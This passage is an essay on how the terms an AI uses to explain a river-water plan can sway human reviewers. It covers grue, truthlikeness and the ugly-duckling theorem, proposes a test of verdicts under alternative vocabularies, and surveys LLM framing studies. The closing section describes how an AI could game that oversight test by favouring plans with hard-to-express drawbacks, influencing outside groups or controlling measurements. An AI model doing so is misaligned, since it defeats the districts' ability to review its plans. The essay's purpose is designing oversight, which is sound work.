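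Scientists who explain their work to the public have a similar problem. McKaughan and Elliott (2013), in *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, recommend using helpful frames in a way that lets people "backtrack" to relatively uncontroversial facts. They suggest pointing out a frame's weaknesses, separating well-supported findings from speculation and acknowledging the main alternatives. An AI that taught "adequate" this way would add that the term doesn't account for how the districts share the water, and would show the deliveries to each district.

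If the AI taught the three favourable considerations and also admitted three unfavourable ones that they leave out, the toy reviewer would have three on each side and would no longer approve the plan automatically. An AI that still thought the plan was good would have to argue openly that the extra water was worth losing the wetland.

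## Why no judgement survives every redescription

No verdict that separates good plans from bad ones can be reached in every vocabulary. In a vocabulary whose only term is "plan", every proposal has the same description, so a reviewer confined to it must approve everything or reject everything. Every teacher has to choose some vocabulary, and a reviewer who responds by trusting only the verdicts she would reach in all of them is left with no useful ones.

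She could exclude vocabularies as crude as that one, but others leave nothing out and still reverse ordinary judgements about what the evidence supports, which theory is closer to the truth and which things are alike.

### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for an argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the argument using the example of a researcher who has examined many emeralds and found them all green. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

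Every emerald recorded in the researcher's notebook is both green and grue, so these cases seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as they support "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

Goodman argues that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" means "green if examined before 2030, and blue otherwise", and its partner "bleen" means "blue if examined before 2030, and green otherwise". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would instead need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise". The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so there is no logical or grammatical reason to reject "grue" in favour of "green".

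Machine learning has the same problem. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts an early argument by Mitchell that any set of training examples fits many generalisations, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. A learner that only repeated its examples would not have to choose, but it could not make predictions about new cases.

A grue-like term can be worth testing. Suppose the river system ran smoothly in every trial season, with engineers watching. The records fit both "runs smoothly" and "runs smoothly when watched and roughly when not" equally well. The second description has the same form as "grue", but a careful reviewer would want to test it before the engineers went home, so she can't protect herself by banning every term of this kind.

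### Reversing a weather forecast

Karl Popper wanted to show that science can progress from one false theory to another that is closer to the truth. If there are eight planets, someone who thinks there are nine is closer than someone who thinks there are nine billion. One simple way to measure closeness is to count a theory's mistakes, but the philosopher David Miller argued in the 1970s that the count depends on the language used to state the theory.

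In Miller's example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is therefore hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

| Theory | Mistakes | The same theory in the new terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
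| A: cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| B: cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

In the old terms, Theory A is wrong only about the heat, while Theory B is wrong about everything. In the new terms, Theory A is wrong about everything, because weather that is cold, rainy and windy is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. Theory B is now wrong only about the heat, because cold, dry weather is Minnesotan and cold, still weather is Arizonan.

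The old and new terms can be defined from each other. Weather is rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true of it or both false, so a native speaker of the new language could call "rainy" an artificial compound, just as a speaker of the old language might call "Minnesotan" one.

A reviewer who counts targets faces the same problem. Suppose the targets for the river are enough water, low cost and fair shares. One plan misses only the water target and another misses all three. If somebody keeps the water target and redefines the other two following Miller's pattern, the second plan meets two targets and the first meets none.

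The philosopher Pavel Tichý replied that the two languages don't really translate into each other. In each language, the eight possible kinds of weather can be placed at the corners of a cube so that neighbouring corners differ in one respect. "Cold, rainy, windy" is next to the truth on one cube, but its supposed translation is at the corner opposite the truth on the other. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, the two sentences mean different things and the contradiction disappears. But then two groups of forecasters could study the same sky and end up at very different distances from the truth, and no common measure would show which group had done better.

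### Three plans and eight categories

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved that if every possible predicate counts equally, and predicates that pick out the same things count as one, then every pair of distinct objects shares the same number of predicates. He named this the "ugly duckling" theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

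Take three river plans. F and G share water fairly, and U does not. A predicate can apply to any selection of the three, which gives eight possibilities:

- none of them;
- F only, G only, or U only;
- F and G, F and U, or G and U;
- all three.

F and G share exactly two predicates, the one that applies to just those two ("fair") and the one that applies to all three. F and U also share exactly two, as do G and U. With n objects, any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate that applies to both can still include or exclude each of the remaining n − 2 objects.

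Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem about the influence of language. People avoid the result in practice because they don't give every predicate equal weight. English has a short word for what F and G have in common, but only "F or U" for the other pair.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) formalises this escape by giving a category more weight if a short computer program can generate it. A program of length L gets the weight e^(−βL), where β sets how strongly shortness counts. If β is 1, "fair" takes a program of length 1 and "F or U" takes one of length 3, then "fair" counts about seven times as much, so F is more similar to G than to U. As β approaches zero, the weights even out and the result approaches that of the ugly duckling theorem, in which any two distinct objects are equally similar.

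But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a single symbol for "F or U", the weights could be reversed. The philosopher David Lewis made the same point about theories, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Crash Course on Naturalness* (2024). If "F" applies to all and only the things in worlds where some theory is true, then that theory, however complicated, can be stated as "everything is F". An AI could likewise replace a million valve settings with one new word and call the plan simple, although all the complexity would be in learning the word.

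### Translating a vocabulary or losing part of it

Miller's two languages sort the weather into the same eight kinds, so in the partition model they have the same cells under different names. A reviewer who has decided directly which kinds to accept can therefore translate her decision without changing it. For example, approving only hot, rainy, windy days is the same as approving only hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan ones. The translation reverses her judgement only if she reached it by counting targets, comparing similarity or preferring the shorter description, because those methods depend on which terms she treats as basic.

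"Adequate" is different, because no translation can recover from the word alone how the districts shared the water. *Technical Note*, on machine learning, describes a similar distinction that Rendell drew in 1986. A learner has an "exclusive" bias if it can't consider certain concepts at all, often because its language can't express them. It has a "preferential" bias if it can consider them but favours others.

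These problems need different remedies. If a vocabulary is coarse, somebody has to add the missing distinction. If two vocabularies translate fully into each other but still lead to different verdicts, more facts won't help, and the reviewer has to ask why she gave certain terms equal weight.

If a verdict reverses when the case is described in different terms, that is therefore only weak evidence against the verdict until somebody gives a reason to take those terms seriously. Otherwise, an AI whose plan was rejected could always challenge the rejection by constructing terms in which the plan met more targets.

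### Natural properties and familiar words

One answer is that some terms match the world better than others. Lewis called the properties that such terms name "natural". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge, and ranked the rest by how briefly they can be defined in terms of those. Being green would then be more natural than being grue, whatever language people spoke. On this view, there is reason to take "rainy" seriously as a term, but probably not "Minnesotan".

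Critics object that nobody could know which properties are natural, because a physicist with a successful theory might still have stated it in the wrong terms. Sider replies that a theory's success is good but fallible evidence that its terms are the right ones, just as seeing a table is evidence that there is one.

That reply may work for physics, but it doesn't help the river reviewer much. Sider doubts that there is always an objective answer to which of two properties is more natural, such as being money or being a rock. Ranking "adequate" against "went short" would be even harder. Both are far removed from mass and charge, and "went short" matters to the farmers for reasons unrelated to physics.

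Goodman relied on past use instead. A predicate is more "entrenched" the more often people have used it, or another that applies to the same things, to make predictions from past cases. If two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman prefers the one with the better-entrenched predicates. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have long generalised about green things.

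Goodman's rule of entrenchment explains a habit without showing that the habit is a good one, and Goodman thought no one could ask for more. The greater danger for a reviewer is that the rule favours terms people already use. In 1974, "personal relationship" was far better entrenched than "sexual harassment", and the judge who dismissed Paulette Barnes's claim used the familiar category. Goodman's rule chooses between predictions that the evidence supports equally, so it doesn't forbid new concepts. But a board that used it to test vocabularies in general would be least likely to accept the newest terms, including those people had coined because the old ones were inadequate.

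### Human needs and the people affected

Queloz proposes that a concept gets its authority from meeting people's needs. This standard applies equally to new and old words, and it explains why nobody says "Minnesotan". Most people want to know whether to take an umbrella, and they can't learn that from the word.

Even so, some people could need a word for Minnesotan weather. Imagine a crop whose seeds sprout in hot weather and then need rain, but in cold weather lie dormant and rot if they get wet. Its growers want heat and rain to come together or not at all, so they might well coin such a word. A concept's usefulness depends on what somebody is trying to do. The main objection to this test is that people's aims conflict, as those of the AI and the three districts do.

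The districts could settle this by giving priority to the terms used by the people the plan would affect. Those people often know things that the planner's vocabulary leaves out, and they have a reason to mention them. Their terms also form a short list, unlike the set of all possible vocabularies.

However, somebody has to decide who is affected, and that decision already uses a vocabulary. A board that thinks of harm as lost water will invite the farmers but may forget the people who fish in the wetland. Affected people can also describe their own situation badly, as Wendy Sanford did when she blamed herself for her depression. They also have their own interests, as did the companies that helped to write the pyramid-scheme bill that affected them. It is therefore reasonable to hear affected people, but not to treat their terms as final.

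### Choosing between rival concepts of fairness

All these tests rely on some idea of what makes one concept better than another. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks what happens when that idea is in dispute. Another community might have a word that works just as "ought" does in English. Its members use the word to decide what to do and to criticise those who do otherwise, but they apply it to different acts. If English speakers ask which concept people ought to use, they are already relying on their own "ought". The other community would ask with their own word, and each side might find that its own concept was the one to use.

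Suppose two districts call a plan fair if each district's share of the water matches what it paid, while the third calls a plan fair if nobody falls below a minimum. The board can't settle the dispute by asking which definition it would be fair to adopt, since each side can answer by its own definition. If the board asks which would be "better" instead, the dispute becomes one about what "better" means.

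One could reply that two words with exactly the same role in people's decisions must refer to the same thing. The communities would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one of them would be wrong about it. That would remove the rivalry between the concepts, but we still wouldn't know which community was mistaken.

Shamik Dasgupta raises a similar problem for natural properties by inventing "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green. If a defender says that natural properties matter because things that share them are similar, Dasgupta replies that things that share gratural properties are "grimilar", and asks why similarity should matter more. The encyclopedia's entry on natural properties doubts that any claim about what is valuable in itself could meet such a demand for justification. If so, the demand is too strong to count against naturalness in particular,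 and a board that can't justify its idea of fairness from a wholly neutral position is no worse off than anyone else.

The board can still set modest conditions for admitting an alternative vocabulary. The proposer should be able to name a purpose for it other than changing this verdict. This condition excludes Miller-style targets but admits "runs smoothly when watched". People other than the planner should be able to apply the vocabulary to real cases. It should also express a difference that someone with a stake in the plan cares about, or give a reason to reweigh the known differences. These conditions reflect values, so the districts should be able to challenge them too. But if the third district proposes "went short in July" and the AI proposes "adequate", the reviewer can consider the case in both vocabularies without first proving that either contains the right concept of a shortage.

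## Testing whether a verdict survives other vocabularies

A reviewer may approve the river plan when she judges it by whether seasons are "adequate", then reject it when she judges it by whether any district "went short in July". One person's change of mind is hard to interpret, because she may have been tired or may have liked the farmer who explained the second term. The districts could learn more from an experiment that tests whether approval is a surviving verdict, meaning one that stays the same when people judge the plan under a stated set of alternative conceptualizations. An alternative conceptualization describes the same plan in a different vocabulary, with the same facts available.

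The set of vocabularies has to be stated because no useful verdict survives every possible one. The districts would admit only vocabularies that meet modest conditions, such as having a purpose other than changing this verdict.

### The procedure

1. Before anyone teaches the reviewers anything, ask them what they would want to know about any plan for sharing the river, and keep their answers.
2. Give every reviewer access to the underlying facts, in a form that doesn't depend on the AI's terms.
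3. Ask people or systems with no stake in approval to write their own vocabularies for the plan, and ask the farmers, fishers and valve operators for theirs.
4. Assign reviewers to vocabularies at random, and teach each group only one.
5. Record each reviewer's verdict, her reasons and every consideration she mentions.
6. Where verdicts differ, find the distinction that explains the difference.
7. Teach everybody the combined vocabulary and have them judge again.

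The answers from step 1 are the only evidence of what the reviewers cared about before the lessons. People forget many of their own objectives, so after the reviewers write their answers, they should see a master list compiled by several parties. The facts in step 2 should include daily deliveries to each district, not just a count of adequate seasons.

### Separate groups or two verdicts from one person

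Pollsters use a simpler version of this design called a split ballot, in which random halves of a sample answer differently worded versions of a question. The disease problem was tested this way. Because the split is random, the halves should differ only by chance, apart from the wording they see.

The river test uses weeks of lessons instead of a reworded question, so more can go wrong. The same instructor should teach every vocabulary for the same length of time and with equally good examples. Otherwise, as with Manne's course, nobody could separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the teaching.

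The test requires fewer people if each person judges twice, once under each vocabulary. Suppose 70 percent approve under the AI's vocabulary and 50 percent under the farmers', because 25 of every 100 reviewers switch from approval to rejection and 5 switch the other way. About 57 people would be enough to detect this change reliably, compared with a total of 186 people split between two separate groups.

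But reviewers can't unlearn "adequate" before they start on the farmers' terms, so they know both vocabularies when they give their second verdict. Druckman found that framing effects largely disappeared among people who had read both versions. Some reviewers may also repeat their first verdict to appear consistent. Separate groups are therefore better for testing how each vocabulary alone affects the verdict. The second judgement in step 7 instead shows what people decide once they have all the vocabularies.

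### How many reviewers it takes

If p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates under two vocabularies and p̄ is their average, the usual formula for the number of reviewers in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 70 percent approval from 50 percent, each group needs

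[1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.04 ≈ 93 reviewers.

Detecting a difference between 60 and 50 percent takes nearly 390 reviewers per group, and detecting one between 54 and 50 percent, about the average effect in the news-framing experiments, takes roughly 2,450. With only ten reviewers per group, even a difference between 70 and 50 percent would be statistically significant at most about one time in seven.

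A small panel therefore has to rely on reasons rather than percentages. If one reviewer rejects the plan because the eastern district gets almost nothing in July, the others can look up the July deliveries. If she is right, her objection holds even if no one else noticed the problem.

### Barring the disputed word

Suppose one reviewer insists that last season was adequate and another insists that it wasn't. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way of finding out whether such people disagree about anything besides a word:

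1. Bar the disputed term.
2. Ask whether they can state, without using the term, some part of the original dispute on which they still disagree.
3. If they can, the dispute is about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably only about the word.

Chalmers illustrates verbal disputes with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. People who agree about every movement can still argue over whether the man "goes round" the squirrel, but they have nothing left to argue about once they describe the movements instead.

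In the river case, the instructor would bar "adequate" and close substitutes such as "sufficient". The two reviewers might then agree that total deliveries met total demand, that one district got 40 of the 100 units it needed, and that the other two districts owe it compensation. If so, their dispute was only about the word "adequate". If one of them thinks that nobody owes the district anything, they have found their real disagreement. They can repeat the procedure with "owe" if they also use that word differently.

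The reviewers can also use two labels. "Adequate₁" could mean that total deliveries met total demand, and "adequate₂" that every district got what it needed. They can then discuss which of these standards a plan must meet to deserve approval.

The method can fail when people have no other words for what they disagree about. If "good" were somebody's only moral term, barring it would leave them unable to restate a real moral disagreement. Chalmers argues that such cases are rare in a language as rich as English. They would be common in a vocabulary of three newly taught terms, so reviewers should be free to use all of ordinary English when they restate a dispute.

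Reviewers can also agree in wording only. Two reviewers may both approve the plan as "fair", one because each district gets the same amount and the other because each gets what it paid for. Barring the main terms is therefore worthwhile even when the verdicts match.

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply that people should declare it over. The districts shouldn't be too quick to declare theirs over. Chalmers points out that words can have serious consequences in laws and contracts, and if the districts' contract with the AI promises "adequate" deliveries, the meaning of that word decides what they can enforce.

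### Changing one concept at a time

Barring a word helps when the reviewers know which word divides them, but they may not know if they have learned whole vocabularies. Scientists have a similar problem when a result depends on one of many small decisions about how to prepare the data. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, note that such decisions are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory.

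In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) propose repeating the analysis for every reasonable combination of these decisions. Their example is a pair of studies on whether women's religious and political views change with fertility during the menstrual cycle, and whether the change differs between single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, whom to exclude, and who counted as single. They found a statistically significant effect on religiosity in the first study. Steegen et al. reran that study's analysis with all 120 consistent combinations of reasonable decisions, and only 7 produced a significant effect.

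For the second study, Steegen et al. ran 210 combinations, and about half gave a significant effect on women's social attitudes. The result depended largely on whether the concept "single" included women who chose the questionnaire answer "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant if these women counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship.

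The districts could borrow this idea by varying one concept at a time. One group would learn the AI's vocabulary unchanged. A second would learn it with "adequate" redefined so that every district must get what it needs, and a third with "July shortage" in place of "recoverable shortfall". If only the second group reached different verdicts, the definition of "adequate" would be the likely cause. A computer can run 210 analyses in minutes, but people can't learn 210 vocabularies, so the districts would have to test only the few concepts that seem most likely to matter.

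Steegen et al. acknowledge that deciding which options are reasonable takes judgement, and they don't set a pass mark. The river test shouldn't have one either. A verdict that survives nine vocabularies out of ten isn't 90 percent likely to be right, because the tenth may be the only one that mentions the farmers. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* proposes collecting the options from many people to make the analysis more objective, and the districts could collect vocabularies from several independent groups for the same reason. (*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) demonstrates the approach on a project about word associations across many languages.)

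### Shared blind spots

In the simplified model in which each vocabulary names three of the plan's ten considerations, 22 of the 120 possible vocabularies, or 18 percent, lead to approval. If the plan is bad, the probability that three independently chosen vocabularies all lead to this mistake is (22/120)³, or about 0.6 percent.

This protection disappears if the people who write the vocabularies overlook the same drawbacks. The table shows what happens when some of the plan's seven drawbacks are missing from every vocabulary and each vocabulary names three of the remaining considerations at random.

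| Drawbacks that everyone overlooks | One vocabulary leads to approval | Three vocabularies all lead to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 34% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Three engineers who trained together may well have the same gaps in their vocabularies, and so may three language models that learned from much of the same text. A vocabulary from someone who fishes in the wetland could add more to the test than vocabularies from ten more engineers.

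Requiring every group to approve would also block many good plans. If seven considerations favoured a plan and three counted against it, one random vocabulary would lead to approval 82 percent of the time, but three random vocabularies would all lead to approval only 54 percent of the time. When the groups disagree, the districts should therefore combine the vocabularies rather than reject the plan. Three random vocabularies together cover at least six of the ten considerations 89 percent of the time, which is enough to stop the reviewer in the model from approving the bad plan.

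### What each result shows

If approval falls when reviewers learn the farmers' terms, the AI's vocabulary may have left something out. But the farmers' vocabulary may be the worse one, just as a competing story can lead people to ignore useful evidence. If approval stays the same, the plan may be sound, or all the vocabularies may omit the same drawback. The reviewers' reasons help distinguish these explanations.

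| Result | What it may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's group approves. The farmers' group rejects, citing a shortage that the AI's group never mentions. | The AI's vocabulary hid the shortage. | Tell the AI's group about the shortage in plain words and ask for a new verdict. |
| The AI's group approves. The farmers' group rejects and never mentions the plan's benefits. | The farmers' vocabulary hid the benefits. | Tell the farmers' group about the benefits in plain words and ask for a new verdict. |
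| Verdicts differ, but both groups mention the same considerations. | The vocabularies change the weights, or the difference is due to chance. | Ask how much each consideration counted, and test more reviewers. |
| All groups approve, for different reasons. | The plan has several strengths, or people mean different things by a word they share. | Bar the shared word and ask for the reasons again. |
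| All groups approve, for the same reasons. | The plan is sound, or every vocabulary omits the same drawback. | Check the answers from before the lessons, and get a vocabulary from a new source. |
| Groups still disagree after learning the combined vocabulary. | They probably value things differently. | Let the districts decide openly which values come first. |

The reviewers' answers from before the lessons are most useful when everyone approves. If several reviewers first wanted to know who would run short of water in a dry year, and nobody mentions it after the lessons, the lessons may have made them stop thinking about the question. They may also have learned something that answered it, so somebody should ask them why they dropped it.

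The districts can check whether the test can detect a problem at all by giving some reviewers a version of the plan with a flaw the organisers know about, such as putting every shortage on one district. If all the groups approve this version as often as the fair one, their agreement about the real plan is weak evidence that it is fair.

### Whether AI reviewers can help

The same AI model could judge the plan under one vocabulary after another, because each new session starts without any memory of the last lesson. Collecting 93 verdicts this way would also cost little. But verdicts from one model would show only how that model responds, and recent studies have found that models' judgements change with the wording.

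In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions about contested political topics. Both questions in a pair were about the same policy, but each used terms preferred by a different side, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models changed sides in 16.9 percent of the pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2 percent. The closed models differed greatly from one another on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent.

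Some of this movement may be reasonable, since the paired terms don't mean exactly the same thing. But all ten models moved, on average, towards the side whose term appeared in the question. This is a bigger concern for the river test, because a panel of different models could lean the same way. Most models also moved towards a user's stated politics, so whoever runs the test shouldn't reveal a preferred verdict to the AI reviewers.

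In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern in four Chinese models from different developers. All four rated news events as more severe when the headline was emotional and less severe when it was positive. Adding the full article reduced the bias by 54 to 80 percent. This supports giving reviewers the underlying facts, although the facts didn't completely remove the influence of the description.

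Newer AI judges are not clearly more consistent than older ones. Averaged over the twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Models also give different answers when the story hasn't changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the stories changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. But verdicts also changed in 4 to 13 percent of cases when the models judged the same story again, so the edits may have had almost no effect. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, which is harder to attribute to variation between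 runs.

The way the question was asked mattered even more. When the researchers moved the instructions, or asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, the verdicts matched only 67.6 percent of the time. The districts should therefore question every AI reviewer in exactly the same way and measure how often each one contradicts itself. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 AI judges with their own repeated answers, and rewording the request still reduced agreement on all four tasks.

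Telling a model to be objective may not make its verdicts more stable. In Hwang, Kim and colleagues' *Framing Matters* (2026), three small models made decisions about medical, legal, moral and family conflicts. Rewriting a case to bring out different values changed 36 to 47 percent of their decisions, while a plain paraphrase changed 18 to 22 percent. Some rewrites arguably changed the facts too, such as one that turned "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". When the models were told to judge objectively, the overall rate of changed decisions rose to just over 50 percent in all three. Each case had two options, so coin tosses would give about the same rate, and the instruction may have made the models erratic rather than more biased. Stronger models might respond differently.

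Better evidence supports showing a model more than one description. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had eight models consider the opposite wording of a question, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise their own answers. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, this reduced the gap in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92 percent on average. The method resembles judging again with a combined vocabulary, but the questions were easier in one respect than the river board's decision. They left out the information needed to answer, so a cautious model could always correctly reply that it didn't know, while the board has to approve or reject the plan.

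Reviewers' reasons matter most in a small test, and AI reviewers are a poor substitute for people in giving them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose between pairs of answers with invented labels. Swapping the dates 2025 and 1950 between the answers shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two other models mentioned them about half the time, and their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. If a river reviewer worked like this, her stated reasons wouldn't show which concept had changed her verdict.

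### Asking an AI for a neutral version

The districts might try to save time by asking a second AI to rewrite the planner's account in neutral terms. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested something similar with 60 news articles. A model produced 540 slanted versions by changing evaluative words, the prominence of the people involved or the order of information, while keeping the facts. Three other models then tried to identify the slant and write a fairer version.

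The models preserved the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but undid only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded changes. Even when a model correctly identified the kind and direction of the slant, it undid just 7.1 percent. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to reverse. The measure counts only the recorded changes, so a rewrite could have become more neutral in other ways. Still, a rewrite of the AI's account would be a weak alternative to one that somebody wrote from the river records.

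AI could be more useful for screening. The districts could flag slanted wording in the AI's lessons using the scoring method of Giannouris and colleagues, in which a model compares each sentence with a plain statement of the fact. A person would then check the flagged wording. But somebody has to write the plain statements first, and the method can't flag a drawback that nobody has listed.

AI reviewers could also suggest distinctions that everyone has missed, such as whether a shortage falls in July or October. People can check the suggestion against the records, so it can be valuable even if the model's own verdict is unstable. These studies used short texts such as news, political questions and personal dilemmas, so they don't show how well the full procedure would work on an AI's plan.

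### Costs and ways round the test

Teaching each of three vocabularies to 93 reviewers, with six weeks of lessons per reviewer, would take 1,674 weeks, or about 32 years of one person's time. That could be worthwhile for a vocabulary that hundreds of river boards were going to adopt. For a single plan, the districts could teach each vocabulary to two or three people and compare only their reasons. Shorter lessons would also take less time, but they might miss effects that build up over weeks of use.

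The people who write the other vocabularies need time and money too. Farmers may not be able to attend meetings during the harvest, and if nobody pays them, the only outside vocabularies may come from organisations with staff to spare. Delay is also harmful when a drought is coming and the current way of sharing the water is worse than the plan.

An AI that expects the test could adapt to it by favouring plans whose drawbacks are hard to express in any familiar vocabulary, influencing the outside groups before they write their vocabularies, or affecting which measurements are available. The districts can make this harder by choosing the outside groups after the AI has submitted its explanation, changing the groups from one plan to the next, and taking measurements with instruments the AI doesn't control. The AI's developers should also avoid rewarding it for passing, because training would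 then favour explanations that pass the test whether or not the plans had improved.
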